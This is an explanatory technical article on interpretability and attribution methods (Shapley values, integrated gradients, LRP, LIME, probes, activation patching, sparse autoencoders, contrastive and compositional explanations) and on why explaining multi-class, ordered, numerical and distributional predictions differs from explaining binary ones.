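# Interpretability methods for multi-class and numerical prediction

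## Kinds of prediction and the main ways of explaining them

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out how a trained machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its output. Some score each input by how much it contributed to one prediction. Others examine a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way, and search them for information or for the components on which a behaviour depends. Researchers built most of these methods around classifiers, often ones that choose between two answers, such as whether a picture contains a cat or whether the next word of a sentence is "he" or "she". Other models choose among a thousand categories, estimate a price or forecast a series of values, and an explanation designed for a yes-or-no answer may not mean the same thing for them. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues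 (2021) observed that most people who explained regression models, which predict a real number, simply borrowed methods from classification, and advised against doing so without adapting them.

### What a model can predict

Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's return on one company's shares. At the close of trading, it receives the returns of the past few days, the recent volatility (how widely those returns have swung) and the day's trading volume. Each of these values is an input feature. One version of the model outputs a number, such as +0.4%. The other outputs a probability for each of three classes, down, flat and up, where flat covers any move smaller than a quarter of a percent.

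A model could use the same inputs to predict other kinds of output. A binary model would predict only whether the share rises. If there are more than two classes, they may be unordered, like the industries a company might belong to, or ordered, like down, flat and up. Mistaking up for down is a worse error than mistaking it for flat, but a standard classifier's formula doesn't reflect this. To show how uncertain a prediction is, a model can output a whole distribution, such as a bell curve centred on +0.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5%. The forecaster can then grade it with an error measure for distributions, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Finally, a model can predict several future steps, such as the return on each of the next five trading days.

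### Logits and softmax

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the share model computes a logit of 0.2 for down, 1.0 for flat and 1.5 for up. The exponentials are 1.22, 2.72 and 4.48, and their sum is 8.42, so the probabilities are 14.5%, 32.3% and 53.2%.

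The ratio between two of these probabilities depends only on the difference between the two logits. Up is 1.65 times as likely as flat because *e* to the power of 0.5 is 1.65, and the logit of down has no bearing on it. The difference between two logits is a contrast, and it is the quantity to explain if the question is "why up and not flat?". (Adding the same amount to all three logits changes no probability.)

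The same increase in a logit can change its probability a lot or very little, depending on the model's prediction before the change. In the example, adding 2 to the logit of up raises its probability from 53% to 89%. If that logit had started at −5, the same addition would have raised the probability only from 0.2% to 1.2%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this as a reason to measure effects on logits.

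With two classes the softmax shrinks to a formula in one variable. If the logits are *a* and *b*, the probability of the first class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

and the contrast a − b equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of zero mean a probability of exactly one half.

### Methods that score the inputs

An attribution is a score for each input feature that measures its contribution to one output of the model. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define the thing to be explained as a function that returns a single real number. For a model with many classes, they use the logit of one target class. Anyone explaining a richer output therefore has to reduce it to one number first, and the choice of that number is part of the explanation.

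Most attribution methods also need some notion of an input feature being absent. A common device is a baseline input, which stands for "nothing known" and from which the method measures change. To see it at work, let the numerical version of the share model be a very simple formula:

forecast = 0.15 + 0.3 × return × volume − 0.1 × volatility

Here return is yesterday's return in percent, volume is a multiple of its normal level, and volatility is in percent. When return is 1, volume is 1.5 and volatility is 2, the forecast is +0.40%. The baseline is a quiet day with a return of 0, a volume of 1 and a volatility of 1, when the forecast is +0.05%. The attributions must add up to the difference between the two forecasts, which is 0.35 percentage points.

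**Shapley values** treat the input features as players in a game and the prediction as the payoff they earn together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's prospects, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied it to the predictions of classifiers. The value of input feature *i* is

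φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where *d* is the number of input features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the model's output when only the members of S are present. The factorials make the result an average over all the orders in which the input features could arrive.

In the share model, introducing volatility lowers the forecast by 0.10 regardless of the order. If the return is introduced before the volume, it adds 0.30 and the volume then adds 0.15. If the volume is introduced first, it adds nothing, because the model multiplies it by a return that is still zero, and the return then adds 0.45. On average, the return adds 0.375 and the volume adds 0.075. Together with −0.10 for volatility, these sum to 0.35, the whole gap. Attributions satisfy conservation when they add up to the output, or to its difference from a reference.

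Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the idea into SHAP, now a widely used family of methods. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction instead of the prediction for one baseline day. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive attributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent input feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

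The uniqueness holds only for a given v(S), which can be defined in more than one way. One can fill in the absent input features from a reference distribution, ignoring the values of those present, or average over the values that tend to accompany those present. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two choices agree only if the input features are independent of one another. Volume and volatility tend to rise together, so the choice can matter a good deal for a share model. Exact calculation also becomes impractical as input features are added, because each one doubles the number of sets. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 or 20 features.

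**Integrated gradients** exploit the fact that a neural network has a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, though the input plainly made the difference. Their remedy is to add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

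IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For the share formula this yields 0.375, 0.075 and −0.10, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods agree here because the formula is simple. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, which determines the output along the whole line. Shapley values split the credit evenly. The researchers concede that preferring either method is somewhat subjective.

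"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defines integrated gradients for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, and recommends a baseline at which that output is near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. The proof of conservation does not depend on either condition and holds for any real-valued output. The paper also notes that conservation is clearly desirable when a network's score is used as a number, as in insurance pricing. However, the proof does not show how to find a neutral baseline for such a model.

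**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it for image classifiers whose output is positive if the picture contains the object and negative if it does not. The output is the relevance of the last neuron. Each neuron *k* then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

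Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼ wⱼₖ / Σₕ aₕ wₕₖ ) Rₖ

where *a* is a neuron's activation and *w* the weight of a connection. Suppose that a small network forecasts +0.40%, and that two neurons contribute +0.60 and −0.20 to it. Those are their relevances. If yesterday's return and the volume feed the first neuron in a ratio of three to one, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. If volume and volatility feed the second equally, each receives −0.10. The totals are 0.45 for the return, 0.05 for volume and −0.10 for volatility, which sum to 0.40. Unlike the calculations above, this one divides up the entire forecast, so it explains the forecast relative to zero without anyone having chosen zero.

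Conservation alone does not make such an explanation sensible. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against it. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that two networks that implement the same function differently can receive different LRP scores. When there are several classes, researchers usually repeat the procedure for each one. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text classifiers and redistributes the score for each possible class separately.

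**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the model's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximate the model *f* near one input with a simpler model *g*, usually a short linear formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly *g* reproduces the outputs of *f*, πₓ gives more weight to cases close to *x*, and Ω penalises complexity. For the share model, one would replace random subsets of the inputs with typical values a few thousand times, record the probability of "up" each time, and fit *g* to the results. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. They do not necessarily add up to the prediction, but Lundberg and Lee found a weighting of the cases that makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values.

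Ribeiro and colleagues say LIME can explain "any classifier or regressor", but their definition covers the probability of one class, and a footnote adds that they explain multiple classes one at a time. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into two classes, Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. A two-colour bar chart can show the whole explanation because a word that raises the probability of one class lowers the probability of the other.

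### Methods that look inside the model

A **probe** is a small model trained to read a property from another model's internal activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used probes to track how an image classifier comes to separate its classes. They leave the classifier unchanged and train softmax(Wh + b) to predict the correct label from one layer's activations *h*. The method was multi-class from the beginning, with ten classes for handwritten digits and a thousand for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error on ImageNet fell almost steadily from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers. A linear regression replaces the softmax when the property is a number, such as the volatility that a hidden layer of the share model might encode.

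A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Probes can also do well on an untrained model. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit classifier before training, its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

**Activation patching** tests whether a model uses an internal activation. The experimenter replaces the activation with the one from another run and measures how the output changes. In an early version on the language model GPT-2, Vig and colleagues measured the ratio of the probabilities of two words. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence, set a single neuron to the value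 it takes with "man", and recorded how much the ratio changed. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead measured the probability of one correct answer.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. A clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" supplies the activations. A corrupted run on "The Colosseum is in" shows what the model does with the other landmark. The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single activation restored from the clean run. They recommend measuring the logit difference (LD) between the two answers, Paris and Rome, on a scale set by the first two runs:

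effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch, patching the component has restored half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this test differs from the reverse experiment, which places a corrupted activation in a clean run. Restoring the behaviour shows that the patched activation is sufficient for it, whereas the reverse experiment shows that the activation is necessary if the behaviour breaks. When a model needs two components at once, damaging either one breaks the behaviour, but both must be restored to recover any of it.

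The same method can be applied to models that don't use words. For the share model, the two runs could use the same day with heavy and with normal volume, and the forecast could replace the logit difference. But the logit difference ignores any component that raises both answers equally, and a single forecast lacks this advantage because there is no second answer to subtract.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. The motive is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the code for an activation vector *x*, the reconstruction and the training loss are

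c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc, loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the last term of the loss penalises the total size of the code, which pushes most of its entries to zero. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the more general form, with separate weights for encoding and decoding. Each entry of *c* is a latent, which may represent a concept inside the model. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit of "s" as the next token.

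An SAE's training loss depends on the model's activations and not on its prediction, so the same training applies unchanged to a classifier and to a model that outputs a number. SAEs were not designed to explain outputs. Early ones worked directly on images and found things like edges, according to the short history in *Position* (2025). Linking an SAE's latents to the prediction takes a further step, such as removing or patching a latent, and the kind of output matters at that step. In the models that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the latents' advantage in interpretability over other decompositions faded in the later layers, which is a slight drawback because those layers are closest to the prediction.

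### Why two outcomes are the easy case

A single number fully describes a binary prediction, since the probability of "not up" is one minus the probability of "up". *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) notes that Shapley values apply directly to two classes for this reason, because the method requires a single number and the log-odds provide it.

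The log-odds also have a natural zero, where the model favours neither answer. Bach and colleagues built LRP around this point as the state of maximal uncertainty. An explanation relative to it shows why the model favoured one answer over the other, which is what most people want to know.

With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other. A negative score for "up" is a positive score of the same size for "not up", so one set of attributions explains both classes. Other kinds of output lack some or all of these properties.

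| Output | Example | Does one number hold it? | Is there a natural reference? | Is evidence for one outcome evidence against the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Rises or not | Yes | Yes, log-odds of zero | Yes |
| Unordered classes | The company's industry | No | No | Only within a chosen pair |
| Ordered classes | Down, flat, up | Only if the model uses a single score with cut-offs | No | Between the two ends, but not for the middle |
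| Real number | +0.4% | Yes | No | Only as "higher" or "lower" than a chosen value |
| Distribution | A bell curve of returns | No | No | No |
| Path | Five daily returns | No | No | No |

With three classes, two probabilities can vary freely and determine the third. In general, as Noé and colleagues put it, a prediction over D classes is a point in a space of D − 1 dimensions. If most days are flat, a prediction of one third for each class is already a strong claim about tomorrow, so equal probabilities are not a neutral reference. Evidence against one class can also raise the probabilities of several others. In the softmax example, lowering the logit of up by 1 makes the probabilities of down and flat both grow by half. A negative score for up therefore does not show whether the input feature favoured a fall or a quiet day.

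Ordering the classes only partly solves this problem. Some models for ordered classes compute a single score and divide its range at two points, so that low scores mean down, middle scores mean flat and high scores mean up. Anything that raises the score makes up more likely and down less likely. But the probability of flat first rises and then falls as the score increases, so the same increase can make flat more likely on one day and less likely on another.

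A predicted number keeps the first convenience and also has a unit, which a classifier's output lacks. The 0.375 that yesterday's return received above is 0.375 percentage points of forecast return, and Letzgus and colleagues argue that conservation matters more here for that reason. However, there is no longer a decision boundary to use as a reference value. For a return, zero could replace it because zero separates gains from losses, but the share's average return or yesterday's forecast would be just as defensible. For a house price, zero makes little sense. Letzgus and colleagues also mention that a classifier's output doubles as a measure of its own uncertainty, whereas a forecast of +0.4% alone does not show how uncertain it is.

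Predicting a distribution captures uncertainty, but the output is no longer a single number. High volatility, for example, may widen the bell curve without moving its centre. This makes a large gain and a large loss more likely, so high volatility is evidence for both. Attributing only the predicted mean to the inputs would give volatility a score of zero.

A path has the same problem, because each of the five days has its own forecast and needs its own reference value, and an input feature can raise the forecast for one day and lower it for another. If heavy volume adds 0.2 percentage points to tomorrow's forecast return and subtracts 0.2 from the next day's, an attribution for the five-day sum gives volume a score of zero, even though it changed both forecasts.

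## Explaining a choice among three or more classes

Suppose the three-class share model would give down, flat and up equal logits on a day with normal trading volume, so that each had a probability of one third. But the volume is heavy, which adds 1 to the logit for up, 2 to the logit for flat and nothing to the logit for down. The probabilities become 9.0% for down, 66.5% for flat and 24.5% for up.

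Whether heavy volume counted for or against the class up depends on which quantity we explain. The logit of up rose by 1. The average of the three logits also rose by 1, so the centred logit (the logit minus that average) did not change. The probability of up fell from 0.333 to 0.245 because the logit of flat rose more. In the pairwise contrasts, the logit of up fell by 1 relative to flat and rose by 1 relative to down.

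| Quantity explained | Question it answers | Score for heavy volume |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of up | How far did the raw score for up move? | +1 |
| Centred logit of up | Did up gain more than the average class? | 0 |
| Probability of up | Is up more likely than before? | −0.09 |
| Log-odds of up against the rest | The same, on the log-odds scale | −0.43 |
| Contrast with flat | Why up and not flat? | −1 |
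| Contrast with down | Why up and not down? | +1 |

With only two classes, every row after the first would have the same sign, because the centred logit is half the contrast and the probability rises exactly when the contrast does. With a third class, these signs can differ. In this example, an analyst could report that volume "contributed +1 to up" even though it made a rise less likely that day.

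### Why a single logit is a poor target

The first row has a deeper problem than the others. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit. The softmax then gives

e^(zᵢ + g(x)) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + g(x)) = e^g(x) e^zᵢ / ( e^g(x) Σⱼ e^zⱼ ) = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ

where zᵢ is the logit of class *i*. The common factor cancels and every probability stays as it was, for every possible input. This property is called shift invariance. The gradient of each logit does change, from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g, and g can be anything. If one adds five times the volatility to all three logits of the share model, its forecasts stay identical on every day in history, but volatility now looks like a leading reason for down, for flat and for up.

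Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Adding the same function g of the input to every logit can change the gradients but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not determine g.

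Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed the effect on VGG19, an image classifier with a thousand classes. They explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by the gradient of a class's score and draws the result as a heat map over the picture. They then altered the network to add the same amount to every logit, equal to ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the heat map for "soccer ball", which had covered the ball, moved to the top-left corner, as did the one for "maze". Heat maps computed from the probabilities did not move. This tampering was deliberate, and although Lerma and Lucas think ordinary training could conceivably produce something similar, they do not show a case.

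In practice, explanations of single logits often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit behaves like the logarithm of a density, so it is high when the input is a typical member of the class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by training one network with a penalty that strengthened this behaviour and another with a penalty that weakened it. The first network's gradients were better at picking out unimportant pixels, even when the researchers used them to explain an ordinary network, and the second network's gradients were worse. If they are right, a logit's gradient mostly shows what would make a picture more typical of a beagle, not why the network chose beagle over foxhound. They left open why ordinary training would produce this behaviour.

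### Explaining the probability

The obvious fix is to explain each class's probability, which a shared shift cannot change. For Shapley values, this is the one-versus-rest approach, which computes attributions for "up" against "everything else" and then does the same for each of the other classes. According to *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), many existing works use the output probability as the payoff that the input features share. In the example, volume receives −0.09 for up, +0.33 for flat and −0.24 for down. These scores must sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

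Subtracting these values also gives the pairwise comparisons. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains classifiers of financial text, points out that Shapley values are linear, so the attribution for the difference between two classes' probabilities is the difference between their attributions. Volume's attribution is −0.09 − 0.33 = −0.42 for up against flat and +0.15 for up against down. A more elaborate method is useful only if it offers something this subtraction does not.

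Subtraction does not work on every scale. If one explains the log-odds of each class against the rest, volume scores −0.43 for up and +1.38 for flat. The difference is −1.81, but the contrast between up and flat is −1, because the two log-odds compare each class with a different "rest".

Probabilities have a drawback of their own for methods based on gradients. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas work out how the probability p_c of class *c* responds to an input or activation *x*:

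∂p_c/∂x = p_c ( ∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x )

The bracket compares the change in the class's own logit with the probability-weighted average change across all logits. An input feature that raises all logits equally therefore scores zero, as it should. But if the model is nearly certain of one class, that class dominates the average, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does every score. The gradient can also be zero when the model is completely uncertain. At the start of the volume example it is ⅓ × (1 − 1) = 0, although the full step lowers the probability of "up" by nine percentage points. Integrated gradients from normal to heavy volume recover the −0.09.

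For this reason, Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities for methods that integrate along a path, but concede that Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a single point, may do better with logits. They also tried the logarithm of the probability, and with few exceptions the results looked much like those for the probability.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) soon afterwards reported contrary evidence in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They trained image classifiers to output a chosen wrong class whenever a picture contained a planted pattern, so they knew which pixels were responsible. Grad-CAM and related methods located the pattern better when they explained probabilities, while path-based methods did better with logits. The gap narrowed on datasets with more classes, though those datasets also differ in other ways, including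 image size. I don't think this vindicates logits, because a planted pattern is evidence for its class against all the others at once, so the experiment barely tests cases where two classes share evidence.

A related proposal is the weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang published in 2022. It takes the explanation φ for the logit of the target class *t* and subtracts the explanations for all the other classes *s*, each weighted by how strong a rival it is:

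φᵗ(weighted) = φᵗ − Σₛ αₛ φˢ, with αₛ = e^zₛ / Σₖ≠ₜ e^zₖ

For gradients, the weighted contrast is the slope of the target's log-odds against the rest, so it is another form of one-versus-rest explanation. Multiplying it by pₜ(1 − pₜ) gives the slope of the probability, so starting the backward pass at the softmax output instead of the logit computes the contrast scaled by this factor. When the target is up and volume is normal, the other two classes each have a weight of one half, and the score for volume is 1 − ½ × 2 − ½ × 0 = 0. When volume is heavy, flat has a weight of 0.88 and the score is −0.76.

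Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the original experiments. In one, they selected photographs for which a bird-species classifier gave the second most likely species a probability above 10%. The runner-up held, on average, 29% of the top two species' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favourable to the runner-up. The runner-up's share rose to 46% when they applied Grad-CAM to the logit and to 76% when they applied it to the probability. The logit heat maps for the two species were very similar, while the contrastive heat maps, based on the probability, were nearly complementary.

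The reviewers find this result unsurprising, since a map computed from the probability should do well on a test that measures it. They add that researchers had back-propagated from the softmax output long before 2022. They could not reproduce the appearance of the published heat maps. On vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, most of their Grad-CAM maps were nonsense, with or without the contrast, and a method that follows the network's attention worked better. When the second most likely class had a probability below 10%, the advantage in the favourable regions disappeared, and the top class kept 98.1% with the original map and 97.9% with the contrastive one. This is a problem for anyone investigating a confident mistake, because the correct class then has a low probability and hardly affects the explanation.

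### Contrasts between two chosen classes

One can avoid that problem by choosing which class to compare against. The literature on explanation calls the outcome that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil, as in "why a dentist and not a surgeon?". The natural quantity to use is the fact's logit minus the foil's. Adding the same amount g to every logit leaves this difference unchanged, and the difference does not shrink when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one class. Researchers measure the same logit difference in activation patching.

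Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the idea to a network's last hidden layer. The network computes each logit as the product of a weight vector *w* for that class and the layer's activations *h*. The contrast between the fact and the foil is then uᵀh, where u = w(fact) − w(foil). Only the part of *h* that lies along *u* can affect the choice between them, so the method discards the remainder:

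C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h

Suppose h is (2, 1), the weights for up are (1, 1) and those for flat are (0, 1). The logits are 3 and 1, and u is (1, 0). The projection reduces h to (2, 0), which gives logits of 2 and 0. The contrast is still 2, because the projection removed only the second activation, which had added 1 to each logit.

To find out what produced the contrast, Jacovi and colleagues remove something from the input, such as a word, or from the activations, such as all linear traces of a person's gender. They then measure the change in the fact's share of the two probabilities:

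δ = p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)) − q(fact) / (q(fact) + q(foil))

where *p* stands for the probabilities before the removal and *q* for those after it. In the share example, replacing heavy volume with normal volume gives δ = −0.23 for up against flat and +0.23 for up against down. One can hold the foil fixed and rank the words, or hold the word fixed and rank the foils.

Their most informative result came from ranking the foils. They trained a language model to assign short biographies to one of 27 professions. When they removed gender from its activations, the pair that changed most was paralegal and attorney (δ = 0.80), followed by professor and teacher (δ = 0.23). In the training data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. When they masked names and pronouns instead, the share of paralegal fell by 10.5 percentage points against attorney, by 1.2 against accountant and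 by almost nothing against composer. A one-versus-rest score for paralegal might well have shown that names and pronouns mattered, but could not have shown that they mattered for distinguishing paralegals from attorneys.

In a second task, the model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models for this task are known to treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows. Removing the information about shared words changed the choice between "follows" and "neither" by 0.43, but the choice between "follows" and "contradicts" by only 0.006, so the model used this shortcut mainly for the first choice. These results are from 2021, on a language model of that time. The method measures only what the last layer uses, so it could miss a concept that influenced an earlier layer.

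In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) extend the contrast to concepts that an algorithm finds without human labels. They factorise the activations just before the final layer of an image classifier, ResNet50, so that each picture of a given class becomes a sum of non-negative amounts of ten directions, the concepts. They then apply integrated gradients to the contrast between two classes, using the absence of all ten concepts as the baseline. A positive score means that the concept favours the target class over the foil.

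The main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, which the network often confuses. One of the ten concepts drawn from beagle pictures had a strongly negative score, meaning that it occurs in beagles but pushes the network towards foxhound. Another was among the more important concepts for recognising beagles in general but mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart. An ordinary ranking of concepts by their importance to "beagle" would show neither fact.

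To check the scores, Visser and colleagues deleted the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes and measured how far the contrast moved in the predicted direction. It moved further than when they deleted random concepts, and further than when they used the ordinary importance ranking, most clearly for concepts that favoured the foil. However, the ordinary ranking uses unsigned scores, so it was bound to do badly on a test of direction. The study did not test the difference between two signed one-versus-rest attributions, which would have been a stronger baseline.

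A further test, run on 12 target classes, used foils progressively farther from the target in ImageNet's class hierarchy, from another hound to other mammals and beyond. Deleting the top concepts for close pairs also changed the network's preference for dogs over everything else, while the effect for distant pairs was more specific to the two classes. This suggests that the network has little evidence beyond general signs of a dog to tell beagles from foxhounds, which may be why it confuses them.

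Visser and colleagues also divide each score into its effect on the target's logit and its effect on the foil's. For beagle and foxhound, several concepts raise both logits, and they interpret these as shared, dog-like evidence. But because of shift invariance, adding the same function to both logits leaves the total score unchanged while changing the two parts by opposite amounts, so the same predictions are compatible with more shared evidence or with less. The total is safe to interpret, but interpreting the division requires a further argument for using the network's particular logits. The researchers advise caution about the size of the scores, since the factorisation loses information, and rely on rank and sign.

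### Redrawing the curves of an additive model

Some models are simple enough to inspect directly. In a generalised additive model, each input feature has its own curve for each class, and the logit of class *k* is the sum of the heights of the curves:

zₖ = f₁ₖ(x₁) + f₂ₖ(x₂) + … + f_dₖ(x_d)

For two classes, one curve per input feature is enough, and the probability rises wherever the curve rises. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, found that curves can't be read this way once there is a third class. They drew six models with three classes and one input feature. In the first, all three curves rise; in the second, all three fall; and in another, they oscillate. Yet all six models make identical predictions, in which the probability of class A rises throughout and the probabilities of B and C fall. The models differ only by a function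 added to all three curves.

Since the choice among equivalent sets of curves is free, Zhang and colleagues looked for the least misleading one. They set two requirements, which they call axioms:

- Monotonicity: a class's curve may not rise where its log-probability falls on average, or fall where it rises. Formally, the slope of the curve times the average slope of the log-probability must be at least zero, where the average covers all cases with that value of the input feature.
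- Smoothness: among all equivalent sets, the curves must have the smallest total squared slope, with jumps included. This removes artificial kinks that would distract the reader from real ones.

Additive post-processing for interpretability (API) treats each value of each input feature separately. It adds the same number *s* to every class's slope at that value, choosing *s* to minimise Σₖ (slopeₖ + s)² while keeping every sign correct. Without the sign condition, the best *s* would be minus the average slope, which amounts to centring the logits. API then sums the adjusted slopes to rebuild the curves. The predictions do not change, so accuracy is unaffected.

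A suitable *s* always exists. If one logit rises by more than another, the probability of its class is multiplied by a larger factor. The classes that gain probability therefore always have larger slopes than the classes that lose it, so a single threshold can separate the two groups.

The condition on signs matters when one class is dominant. Suppose that flat has a probability of 90%, down and up have 5% each, and a step in volume adds 0 to down, 2 to flat and 1.5 to up. Centring gives −1.17, +0.83 and +0.33, so the curve for up would rise even though its probability falls from 5% to 3.2%. API subtracts 1.5 instead of the average and draws −1.5, +0.5 and 0, so the curve for up is level where the probability falls. The same happens in the example at the start of this section, where API also returns 0 for up. The axiom allows a level curve because it forbids only slopes of the wrong sign.

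The case study used the records of all live births in the United States in 2011, almost four million, with 12 classes: alive, ten leading causes of death, and death from other causes. Plots of such a model usually show every other class relative to a base class, here "alive". In these plots, the curves for all 11 classes of death fall steadily as birthweight rises towards 3,000 grams. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause.

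After API, the model showed that the smallest babies were more likely than heavier babies to die of complications of preterm birth or of respiratory distress. Their risk of sudden unexpected death was only slightly higher, and their risk of dying in an accident was lower. The risk from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kilograms. Medical experts confirmed that these patterns agree with what they know.

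The plots against "alive" were correct as comparisons between each cause of death and survival. Low birthweight reduces the probability of survival so much that nearly every cause gains relative to it, including causes whose own probability falls. The error was to read these relative gains as increases in each cause's own probability. One-versus-rest Shapley values on the probabilities would also avoid this error, but they explain one infant at a time, whereas API shows the whole range of birthweights at once. API's guarantee applies to the average over infants of a given weight, and an individual's risk may move the other way.

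### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues object in principle to one-versus-rest explanations, which explain the probability of each class separately. They argue that a prediction is a distribution over all the classes, and that only the relative sizes of its probabilities matter. Their alternative, the Shapley composition, gives each input feature a single score that is also a distribution over the classes.

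To add such scores together, they borrow an operation from the statistics of proportions, which geologists use for the make-up of rocks. It multiplies two distributions class by class and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

x ⊕ y = (x₁y₁, …, x_D y_D) / Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

The uniform distribution acts as zero, because combining any distribution with it leaves that distribution unchanged. One calculates the Shapley composition of an input feature like an ordinary Shapley value, but with ⊕ in place of addition. Combining the model's average prediction with the compositions of all input features gives exactly the final prediction. In the share example the average prediction is uniform, so the composition for volume is (9.0%, 66.5%, 24.5%) for down, flat and up.

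For calculation, Noé and colleagues convert distributions into coordinates made of logarithms of ratios. With three classes there are two:

c₁ = (1/√2) log( p₁ / p₂ )
c₂ = √(2/3) log( √(p₁p₂) / p₃ )

If class 1 is up, class 2 flat and class 3 down, volume has the coordinates −0.71 and 1.22. The first shows that volume shifted the prediction towards flat relative to up, and the second that it shifted the prediction towards these two together relative to down. The point's distance from the origin, 1.41, measures how strongly volume affected the prediction as a whole.

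The main theorem is that the Shapley composition is the only score with three properties: it is linear in the model, it gives two input features the same score if they contribute equally to every set of the other features, and the scores combine to the difference between the average prediction and the actual one. This holds because ⊕ becomes ordinary addition in these coordinates, so Shapley's original argument applies to each coordinate. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) similarly extends the Shapley framework to models that return several numbers at once.

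The theorem does not show that log-ratios are the right scale, because ordinary Shapley values on the probabilities have the same three properties under ordinary addition. The choice of scale affects which changes look large. A change from 0.1% to 1% is as large as a change from 5% to about 34% on the log-ratio scale, but it is less than one percentage point on the probability scale. The log-ratio scale is probably better for a rare class that matters, such as a market crash, but it gives weight to noise if nobody would act on a 1% probability of the class.

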